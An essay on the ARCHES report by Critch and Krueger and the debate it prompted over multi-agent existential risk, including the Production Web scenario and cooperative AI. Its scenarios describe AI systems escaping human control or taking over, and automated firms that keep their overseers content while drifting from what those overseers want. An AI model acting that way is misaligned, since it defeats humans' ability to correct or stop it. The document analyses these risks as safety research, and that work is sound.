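# The Reception of ARCHES and Its Influence on Cooperative and Multi-Agent AI Safety

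## What ARCHES argued and how its concepts were received

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a long report on how technical AI research could lower the risk of human extinction. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Most earlier technical work on catastrophic risks from AI dealt with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act according to someone's values, and usually considered only one system and one person. Critch and Krueger treated this as the simplest of several cases and asked what happens when many people use many systems.

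ARCHES is written for AI researchers who already have some interest in existential risk and want to know what technical problems it raises. It does not try to show that extinction is likely, and its case for studying the risk is short. Nature has not wiped out humanity in the past hundred centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a first event after n quiet periods at 1/(n+2), therefore gives about a 1% chance at most of a natural extinction in the next century. If extinction does happen that soon, human activity will very probably have caused it, and AI is one possible cause.

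ARCHES defines existential safety as preventing AI from causing human extinction. AI safety is broader and also covers smaller harms, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction because people can agree more easily on what it is than on which futures that humanity survives count as catastrophes. A technique that makes today's systems safe may also work on stronger ones, or it may fail on them and give its users false confidence. Problems that researchers usually treat as ethics, such as who is accountable for an automated decision, could also affect human survival once the decisions are large enough.

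### Prepotence and human fragility

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. A "system" here is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, so a thousand programs belonging to rival firms could be prepotent together even if no single one of them is.

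Prepotence is a weaker property than superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think a narrower ability might be enough: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers at research, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can intervene, or persuading nations to cede control. They compare the fast copier to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host because it only has to get past the immune system. They also read Bostrom's arguments as assuming that a dangerous system would approximate a rational agent, and they wanted to drop that assumption. CHAI's notice *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020) put the danger more strongly than the report does, calling the threat from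 prepotence "arguably inevitable".

A prepotent system need not kill anyone. For the lethal kind Critch and Krueger use the term misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), meaning prepotent AI whose deployment humanity could not survive. They sort the ways it might come into use with a chain of questions about its developers, which yields five types:

- Uncoordinated development: no single team was mainly responsible for building the technology.
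- Unrecognized prepotence: a team built it without seeing that it was, or would become, prepotent.
- Unrecognized misalignment: the team recognized the prepotence but wrongly believed that humanity would survive.
- Involuntary deployment: the team understood the danger, and the technology got out against its wishes, for instance through an accident or a theft.
- Voluntary deployment: the team released it on purpose, out of indifference, malice or confusion.

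Critch and Krueger give what they call the human fragility argument for expecting prepotent AI to be lethal. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and radiation, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. A prepotent technology would, by definition, change the Earth globally and unstoppably. Each particular route to an uninhabitable planet is unlikely, but there are so many routes that the chance of at least one occurring is much higher. On this view, an arbitrary prepotent system is like an arbitrary planet, which would probably not support human life.

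Rohin Shah, who wrote the research digest Alignment Newsletter, reviewed ARCHES there in June 2020 and did not accept this step. Shah objected that a capable AI could easily keep humans alive if it wanted to, so the real question is which systems people will build. This seems right as a reply to the comparison with planets, since nobody picks AI systems at random. It is a weaker reply to Critch and Krueger's formal argument, which covers only systems that people deploy "absent any effort" to make them safe. They also write that the risk depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, which human effort can shift. Shah's objection is weakest for systems that cannot want anything. A fast replicator, or an economy of automated firms that no one designed as a whole, might have ample power to keep people alive but no process that aims to do so.

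In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger call trying to build prepotent AI, even a benign kind, an unnecessary risk "from many perspectives" and ask why people would not build beneficial AI that is not prepotent. Critch was blunter on the Future of Life Institute's podcast later that year, saying that human frailty "implies don't make prepotent AI". *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an October 2020 essay, quotes this remark and agrees with it, arguing that prepotent AI by definition means a loss of control.

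A commenter on an online forum found no argument in ARCHES that prepotent AI is decisively more dangerous than its absence, and suspected that avoiding it might be unworkable. The commenter reasoned that a treaty able to make prepotent AI impossible everywhere would itself be a prepotent agency. An ordinary treaty would not be prepotent under the definition in ARCHES, because humans could dissolve it if they all agreed to. A treaty that relied on automated enforcement nobody could switch off would come much closer to meeting the definition, and a permanent worldwide ban might need such enforcement.

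### Delegation and the multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which humans who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. The term describes the relation from the humans' side and does not require AI systems to have a point of view. The labels for each type of delegation give the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second: single/single, single/multi (one stakeholder, several systems), multi/single (several stakeholders sharing one system) and multi/multi. A company or a government may count as one stakeholder if it is organized well enough for a system to treat it like one person.

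ARCHES avoids calling all of this alignment because the term has a fairly clear meaning only for one system and one person. It is much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with several people who disagree, or whether a group of systems is aligned when each serves its own user or only when the group as a whole behaves well.

ARCHES argues that successful delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining command when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down. In the paper's example, a chief executive, Alice, has to understand roughly how her employee Bob works and explain her wishes to him, and she also needs to be able to revoke his building access if he starts behaving erratically.

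Critch and Krueger use the multiplicity thesis to argue that the single/single case would not last. If a laboratory learns how to get one powerful system to do what one owner asks, outsiders will have a strong motive to seek a share of the control, because the system could affect them so much. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, having never settled the question while success looked doubtful. Either development would leave one system with several stakeholders. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do would have reason to build their own. There would then be many systems as well as many stakeholders, which is multi/multi delegation. The thesis concerns incentives, which Critch and Krueger say "will likely exist" soon after the breakthrough, and a government or a firm might still resist them.

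If the thesis holds, progress on single/single delegation helps research on the harder cases, which build on it, but turning that progress into products can do harm. Several companies may release systems that each serve their own customers well, while nobody has designed for how the systems affect one another. Societies often learn to correct premature releases by living through the consequences, but they cannot learn this way from extinction.

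In one ARCHES example of uncoordinated MPAI development, people set up autonomous corporations one at a time, in finance or supply chains and later perhaps in mining and oil drilling. If the corporations can eventually sustain and expand an economy without humans, people lose the leverage that trade might have given them over it. The corporations' combined consumption and waste could then make the Earth unlivable, even if none of them aimed to harm anyone. No single team would have been responsible for checking the economy as a whole.

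How urgent this is depends on whether people could manage a world of many systems by ordinary political means. For the optimistic view, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban ozone-depleting CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the protocols of the internet, which engineers agreed on without a formal hierarchy. For the pessimistic view, they cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a sudden market collapse that arose from competing parties' use of trading algorithms. They also imagine that in ten years half of all humans will be able to think a thousand times faster than today. This might speed up science and diplomacy, but also pollution and attempts to seize power.

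None of these precedents is similar enough to the case to settle it. The optimists' best precedent is a treaty that took fourteen years, which is quick for a treaty but may be too slow if copies of a powerful system spread soon after the first success. The flash crash is good evidence that algorithms can interact in ways their owners did not foresee, but weak evidence about extinction.

Critch and Krueger offer a value judgment, which they call multi/multi preparedness, rather than a forecast of which view will prove right. They hold that it is wise to think in technical detail about the challenges of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. One can accept this without concluding that anyone should stop working on single systems. Despite the disagreement over fragility, Shah praised the report's directness and its analysis of the single and multi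 cases.

### The research directions

Most of ARCHES is a catalog of 29 research directions. Twelve concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi. Critch and Krueger discuss each direction under the simplest case where it applies, so the count of four understates their interest in multi/multi delegation. Transparency, for instance, appears under single/single although it matters in every case. A typical entry has an analogy from human society, a scenario in which the work would help to prevent extinction, pointers to existing research, and a discussion of how the same work could do harm. Critch and Krueger remark that leaving out every direction with possible bad side effects would have left them almost nothing to publish.

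The final direction, human-compatible equilibria, illustrates the multi/multi part. In its example, Alice now runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors rank higher in search results because they pay specialist firms, so she outsources first the layout, then the headlines, and finally the writing itself. ARCHES asks which economic and social roles would give nobody a reason to replace the human in this way.

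To make the question precise, Critch and Krueger borrow the concept of program equilibrium from game theory. Two players each submit a computer program, and the interaction between the programs determines each player's payoff. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, on seeing the other's program, has an incentive to replace their own. Let H be a human, Q an AI system, and P a program that models how H makes decisions. Then (H, P, Q) is a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in program equilibrium and how P plays against Q is an excellent predictor of how H plays against Q.

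This assurance is only as good as the model P. A given game may also have no such equilibrium, since people are slower than software, may decide worse, and cannot let others inspect their minds. At this point ARCHES offers a definition and a research problem, and its one easy example is a game that rewards a player for being human, which Critch and Krueger themselves call trivial.

ARCHES does not rank its 29 research directions. The preface states that the paper does not argue for "any particular prioritization", or for existential safety as an overriding ethical priority. Later readers have sometimes missed this, perhaps because Critch published his own ranking of research areas in November 2020, drawing on views he had formed mostly through writing ARCHES.

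### The terms after 2020

The October 2020 essay shows how the vocabulary could help a sympathetic reader. Its author had assumed, without examining the assumption, that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. The author learned from Critch's interview and the report that systems that each do what their own users want can still produce a disaster together, much as drivers who each want to get to work produce pollution. The author had never seen this point raised on the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the field's discussion takes place, and urged researchers to adopt the terms "existential safety", "delegation" and "prepotence". This is one reader's experience, and the author admits to not knowing how common the mistaken assumption was.

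Institutions have adopted the term "existential safety." Critch had complained on the podcast that people used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, which led them to say that self-driving car navigation was not really AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, part of a fellowship program that began in 2021, fund students of "AI existential safety" and make the distinction Critch wanted. Preventing car collisions does not automatically qualify, though the institute calls such work valuable. Qualifying work includes setting out technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk, as ARCHES does. Fellows also join the institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a network of researchers and professors. The institute will take no new fellowship applications in the fall of 2026 while it reassesses the program.

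The institute had hosted an interview with Critch about ARCHES, but its fellowship page does not credit the report with the term "AI existential safety." The institute also defines existential catastrophe more broadly than ARCHES does, as anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, with extinction as one example. A book chapter on the field's history, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, also uses "AI existential safety" as the field's name and includes risks morally comparable to extinction. Critch and Krueger had excluded such outcomes to avoid arguing about which ones should count.

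The phrase had reached the business press by December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that eight AI companies had received Ds and Fs for "existential safety". The grades came from an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, which covers nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest existential safety grade, a D+, and six companies fail. Krueger is one of the seven experts who assign the grades. They judge existential safety by four indicators: a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and control, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. None of these indicators specifically measures how different companies' systems would interact.

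## Whether to work first on many agents or on single systems

In 2020, Critch began to rank what ARCHES had left unranked, first in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. In it, Critch said that existential risk will most likely come from externalities, harms that fall on people outside a deal, as many AI systems and their owners compete.

The argument for working first on many agents is that companies will pay for progress on single/single alignment anyway, because a company whose product ignores its customers' wishes loses those customers. No single party causes a harm that arises from the interaction of many systems, so preventing it is nobody's job. Shah's summary of the interview illustrates this with a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody filed an authorization form. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the form or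 given a warning. Since each is only partly to blame, nobody fixes the process. If the multiplicity thesis is right and a world of many owners and many systems follows soon after the first success, then these neglected problems are also the ones that decide whether humanity survives.

Critch recommended that a researcher equally drawn to several topics choose delegation with multiple stakeholders over transparency, and transparency over robustness. Critch added that choosing a relevant topic one finds intellectually enriching matters far more.

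### Critch's scores for research areas

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, turned this view into scores for ten existing fields. The scores, which Critch calls "entirely subjective", are out of ten. A high neglect score means a field has made little technical progress compared with what Critch thinks the world needs.

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
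|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
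| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The helpfulness score depends on how the world is likely to use a field's results, whatever the researchers intend. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, gets 1/10 because companies will mostly use it to sell products and advertisements. Critch extends this criticism to alignment research in general, arguing that better alignment brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them.

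Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by trial and error, only 2/10, which is surprising because he thinks the main danger lies in interaction. He expects companies to use the field to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, and worries that even research on cooperation could help machines cooperate with each other and leave humans out. He rates the field's educational value higher, at 6/10, because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to get a group of agents to behave well.

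Critch gives his high scores to fields that could support regulation. He thinks technical research helps most when researchers anticipate what the public will demand of AI companies and show that the companies can meet those demands. A company can easily dismiss a rule as impossible if the methods for obeying it are ten years away. Accountability gets 8/10 for this reason. Pharmaceutical companies need certification and outside audits to work with dangerous viruses, whereas in 2020 a technology company could develop a dangerous algorithm in private under almost no public rules. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, gets 7/10 because he expects that AI systems will act too fast for humans to monitor and that other algorithms will have to help govern them.

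### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contains several concrete stories of extinction, which the 2020 post lacked. Most are versions of a scenario called the Production Web, which extends the ARCHES example of autonomous corporations.

The story begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software can do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering, and within a few years machines have replaced almost all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Banks run by humans are too slow for the new companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions.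 Goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm to consumers, the usual test in antitrust law. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy what humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

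Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out in every version. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. A much faster version starts with software that brokers deals on its own and reaches self-reproducing factories early in its second year.

Critch calls a process with this insensitivity to detail a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. It may be easier to keep one person from going by changing the whole group's mind than by changing that person's. In the Production Web, the process is competitive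 pressure to produce, which rewards automation regardless of which jobs are automated first. Aligning or shutting down one company's system would therefore not stop it.

Some of these processes are benign, and Critch endorses a proposed market in regulatory services as one that might protect society. Critch also calls work on individual systems and work on the pressures between them "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary". The dispute that followed was mostly about how to divide effort between the two.

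### Whether incentives will solve single-system alignment

David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES with Andrew Critch, objected to the premise about incentives. He does not expect economic incentives to solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. He and Critch therefore disagree about a main reason for turning to multi/multi problems.

Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment at 10%, assuming no special effort by people concerned with the long-term future. As Shah explained under Critch's 2020 post, the figure is that low mainly because of existing incentives, so Shah accepts part of Critch's premise. Shah compared the two kinds of work in three respects:

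- Importance: Shah was inclined to give dangers from interaction a similar probability, while Critch thought them far more likely to cause extinction. Shah's reason was that governments, regulators and security agencies already try to limit such dangers.
- Neglect: this favored the multi-agent side. Among effective altruists, Shah estimated, intent alignment received ten to a hundred times as much effort.
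- Tractability: this favored intent alignment, a single technical problem with fairly clear limits. Problems of interaction call for expertise spread over many fields.

Shah was unsure which of the two to recommend to someone with technical skills. In April 2021 Shah leaned toward intent alignment, but thought the person's own interests should matter more. Krueger had less faith in institutions than Shah and pressed a more extreme form of the ARCHES thought experiment about faster minds, in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter. Shah agreed that this might go badly, but saw little reason to expect such a sudden jump. Shah said that existing institutions supply water and have avoided nuclear war, but conceded that their record on climate change counted somewhat against this optimism.

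Critch assumed that a company releases a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so safety research only brings the release forward. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested that companies instead weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case research that makes reliability easier to achieve gives the world more reliable systems. Critch replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions. Christiano later pointed out that companies in the Production Web adopt less dependable systems because those systems can do more. Critch answered that the threshold is only what each system's own users need, which can fall well short of what humanity needs from all the systems together.

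That answer makes the position consistent but weakens the original argument. If incentives produce only as much alignment as a product's users demand, much of single/single alignment may remain undone, as Krueger feared.

### Whether the firms in the story are simply misaligned

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of alignment, objected that the systems in the Production Web fail in the ordinary way, by not pursuing their own users' goals. Christiano made the same point by asking about particular decisions. He asked why shareholders stop benefiting from a firm's wealth if its AI works for them, and why an AI that can secure electricity for its factories does not work as hard to secure air for its owners when oxygen runs short. He argued that an aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would surely explain this to the board.

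Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is not safe to treat values very close to one as one. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. In a similar calculation in the 2020 post, one must be about 99.99994% sure that each of a million operations will avoid disaster to be even 55% sure that they all will. These figures assume failures are independent and a single one is fatal. Neither assumption fits a company that can notice a mistake and correct it, so the arithmetic is better as a warning about scale than as an estimate of risk.

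Critch's other reply explains how the degree of alignment might fall even though each company's AI follows instructions throughout. At first the automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may even discourage one.

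Christiano was not persuaded, and regarded a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving ever further from what they want as a central example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means, but it also matters for what researchers should do. Another participant in the discussion proposed looking at how hard the board's meetings would be. If a few people can correct the system in a couple of days, the alignment problem is small and the main problem is the pressure to skip the meetings. If correcting the system takes nearly as much work as training it did, better alignment methods would help more.

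Shah thought that both failures made the story plausible, and that fixing either would make it much less so. Critch agreed.

### How much competition punishes restraint

A world of aligned firms could still go wrong if looking after people were very expensive, but Christiano argued that it would be cheap. In his example, the average participant in an economy saves and invests 99% of their income, while someone who cares about human welfare saves 95% and spends the rest. Christiano said that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the lower saver's share of it will have fallen by about half.

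The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The low saver's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so the low saver keeps about 69% of the original share. Christiano's point still holds, because a participant who spends five times as much on human needs as the average participant loses less than a third of their original share over an enormous expansion.

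The example assumes that everyone earns the same return on investment. Critch worried about speed, because the most automated companies make deals and build things faster. A firm that grew at half the economy's rate would expand only 100-fold while the economy expanded 10,000-fold, leaving it with 1% of its original share. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much speed a company loses by keeping humans in charge, and neither side had a measurement of that.

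To show how small advantages could add up, Critch imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction within one culture puts efficiency first and makes its host more productive, by steps too small to alarm anyone, until the rival culture feels threatened and copies it. Christiano asked what made the faction more productive, given that people who care about human welfare can also invest now to have influence later. It was also unclear why industries in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and competition would select against it. Critch answered that automated companies could still make bargains that benefit both sides. That is true of any two companies and does not show why the bargains would favor production over people.

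### Whether aligned systems would coordinate by themselves

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that honest AI advisers would lead governments to stop the Production Web. A few powers hold most of the world's wealth and force. They have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. If each government had an AI that would not lie about the coming disaster, its leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. They could suppress dangerous companies at home and bargain with the few rivals that mattered. Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than like cutting carbon emissions, where the benefits are distant and widely shared.

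In 2021 Critch replied that there was at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity accidentally dies out. Critch put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably would not. Shulman also thought that aligning individual systems reasonably well would remove most of the risk.

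Another participant described a case where the advisers are honest but bad at bargaining. Two countries hand military decisions to AI systems that have performed well elsewhere. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, and a crisis triggers them too quickly for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that could not forecast such a war. Still, the case shows that an adviser needs to understand its own limits as well as have good intentions. Shulman's argument is strongest for sudden dangers that a capable adviser can foresee, and weaker for a slow decline, where leaders may hear the warning every year and put off acting on it.

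Kosoy thought that cooperation might follow from single/single alignment, because people could ask their aligned systems to design more cooperative successors. An AI would also have reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought its peers might do the same. Kosoy was not certain of this and wanted more research on it. Critch preferred to build systems that fit into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair. Giving everyone a powerful aligned assistant gives each person more power, which could speed up a destructive contest as easily as a constructive one. Handing the design of collective decisions to future AI would also leave people less able to check whether its answers were reasonable.

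### Whether technical research on interaction helps

Someone can accept that interaction is dangerous and still doubt that computer scientists should be the ones to address it. Shah expected governance to handle most of the problem, as it had with earlier problems. Christiano wanted to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks useful for guiding society, and he ranked both multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice well below these. Shulman thought that aligned systems could do the multi-agent research later, and that the more urgent coordination problems are between the humans developing AI now.

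Critch cited smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as a technical idea that had already changed how people cooperate. Critch also welcomed *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, as a rare project that brought together researchers on existential risk and researchers on multi-agent learning. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* recommends multi-agent learning as a place to start thinking about RAAPs. This recommendation is consistent with the field's score of 2/10 for helpfulness, because Critch valued multi-agent learning mainly for what it teaches the people who work in it.

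Two comments under the 2020 post questioned its argument about regulation. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, noted that such companies already have to document their development process for a regulator who can keep a product off the market. Lawmakers could apply the same rules to powerful AI without any new research. Shah argued that preference learning should score well by Critch's standard. If a law requires systems to be fair or not to deceive people, engineers need a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody can write down exactly. Holtman's point applies best to rules about a company's conduct, and Shah's to rules about what a system does. Both leave room for research on interaction, but they weaken the case for giving work on single systems a low score.

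### Later verdicts and the 2026 warnings

In the forum LessWrong's later review of its posts from 2021, readers disagreed about *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. One called it among the most important posts on the subject and had everyone they mentored in alignment study it, because it shows that a catastrophe does not require an agent that takes over the world. The same reader doubted some of its assumptions, especially that companies always make the most efficient change, because large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. Another reader thought that the biggest problems do involve agents with goals and that the post distracts from them.

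By then, the people in the original argument had moved somewhat closer together. Critch said the aim had been only to draw some newcomers to other work, never to get Christiano to leave alignment, and considered simply asking the field to encourage both kinds of work. Christiano thought this would meet less resistance, and denied believing that alignment was the most important thing to work on. In a 2021 comment on the 2020 post, however, Critch wrote that the largest part of the existential risk came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

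Christiano's concern about single systems has grown more urgent. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Two months later he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. The takeover he described is a failure of intent alignment, because the AI systems pursue their own goals and humans cannot stop them.

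In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano judged that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If that is right, commercial incentives have not yet solved single/single alignment, as Krueger predicted. But Christiano also wants the leading laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise China could steal a system partway through its development, and a laboratory that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk slowing down. Christiano most wants to solve the problem of aligning the system, and rivalry between developers is a large part of why there may be too little time.

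## Cooperative AI, TASRA and the question of descent

In December 2020, six months after ARCHES came out, eight researchers proposed a new field called cooperative AI. One of them, Allan Dafoe, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and the other seven worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The field studies how many people and many machines interact, which is close to what ARCHES calls multi/multi delegation, but the dates and citations suggest that the two projects developed in parallel, with some contact between the people involved. ARCHES more clearly influenced papers that Critch and Krueger later wrote with others.

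### What cooperative AI is for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes building machines that can cooperate and tools, such as translation software, that help people cooperate.

They object that the famous successes of existing research came in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side can gain only what the other loses. A computer can solve such games efficiently, but a machine learns nothing about cooperation from them. They are also unusual. Of the 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, nearly all leave some room for joint gain. Yet about 10–15% of machine learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with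 2% in economics.

The agenda names four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means predicting what others will do, often by knowing what they want. Suppose one researcher is willing to work on either of two problems if a colleague joins in, but the colleague cares about only one. If the first researcher does not know this, they may work separately, which leaves both worse off.

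Communication helps when people know the payoffs but are unsure of each other's plans. In the stag hunt, two hunters who pursue a stag together each get 1, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who settles for a hare gets 0. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only for someone at least about 55% sure that the other will come. Announcing "stag" can create that confidence, because a listener who believes the announcement does best to come along.

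Talk alone does not secure cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both betray, each gets 0. If only one betrays, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. A binding commitment by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does would solve the problem, since the other would then be choosing between 1 and 0. Dafoe and colleagues give the everyday example of a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the cars behind pass if their drivers could promise not to take the space.

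The agenda defines institutions broadly, as norms and rules that change the game. For example, a rule can make the same players meet again. If a betrayed player never cooperates afterwards, the player who betrays gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three. The agenda cites the political scientist James Fearon, who conjectures that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of the work.

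### The people outside the deal

Dafoe and colleagues also describe how their research could do harm. Better cooperation within a group can hurt people outside it, as it does in cartels and criminal networks. Many of the abilities that help with cooperation also help with coercion, because knowing what people want shows how to hurt them, and anyone who can make a credible promise can probably make a credible threat.

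The agenda explains commitment with the game of chicken, in which the same commitment can prevent a crash and give one driver an advantage over the other. Two drivers head toward each other. If neither swerves, both get 0, and if both swerve, each gets 1. A driver who can prove that she will go straight prevents the crash, because the other driver would rather swerve and get 0.5. She then gets 1.5, so she gains and the other driver loses compared with both swerving.

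The agenda nevertheless hypothesizes that large and "broadly distributed" gains in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, and the authors expect this benefit to outweigh the harm to outsiders in most cases. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Large cooperative groups also seem to have fared better than small parasitic ones throughout history, from single cells to modern states.

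A lot depends on the gains being broadly distributed. A month earlier, Critch had warned that machines might learn to cooperate with one another and leave humans out. The automated companies in the Production Web are very good at finding mutually beneficial deals, and the people outside those deals die. Dafoe and colleagues take their examples of exclusion from human groups, such as colluding bidders in an auction, and do not consider a case in which all of humanity is excluded. The history is not much help here, because even if larger groups won, the smaller groups they absorbed or pushed aside did not always share in the benefits.

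The agenda does suggest looking for abilities that favor cooperation over coercion. A contract, for instance, needs the consent of everyone who signs it, so it may be safer than a device that lets one party bind itself alone. This distinction makes sense for the parties, but two automated firms can sign a contract without the consent of other people it may affect, such as those who breathe the same air.

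### What the dates and citations show

The agenda's title page dates its first draft to August 2019. Starting on 4 June 2020, its authors sent a statement of the field's aims to possible co-organizers of a workshop. They published the statement on 1 September, before the workshop took place that December at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The published text of ARCHES is dated 11 June 2020, so the plan for cooperative AI was well under way before most people could have read ARCHES.

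Some influence through conversation is still possible. Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch, among many others, for "valuable input and discussion". But they cite ARCHES only once, in a footnote about very recent work, which describes it as an agenda from the AI safety community that "in part emphasizes problems of cooperation". The same footnote mentions a November 2020 paper on cooperation between humans and machines. Researchers usually cite related work this way, rather than work they are building on. Dafoe and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Critch on programs that can read each other's code and so cooperate. Research on such programs also underlies one of the directions in ARCHES, on "open-source equilibria", so part of what the two agendas have in common is older than both.

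Cooperative AI drew on several lines of work that began independently of ARCHES. Dafoe came to the subject through AI governance. With Remco Zwetsloot, he had argued that besides accidents and misuse there are structural risks, which come from the way a technology changes relations between the parties that use it. In 2020 Dafoe argued that people who imagine a single superintelligent agent tend to overlook these risks, including nuclear instability and the erosion of values through competition. At DeepMind, Joel Leibo, Dafoe's co-author on the agenda, had worked with colleagues on social dilemmas since at least 2017. In one of their experiments, agents that gathered apples learned to attack each other more often when apples were scarce. Jesse Clifton, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, had written a research agenda on how advanced AI systems might fail to bargain with one another and end up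 in destructive conflict. The field gained its own funder in 2021, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Dafoe had some influence on Critch. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch lists structural risk among earlier successes in thinking about processes that do not depend on particular agents, but objects that Zwetsloot and Dafoe say little about the feedback that keeps such processes going. In one of the post's stories, two countries set their weapons to retaliate automatically, one detection system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. An analysis of structural risk would consider both better detectors and an end to mutual deterrence, since either would make the accident less likely.

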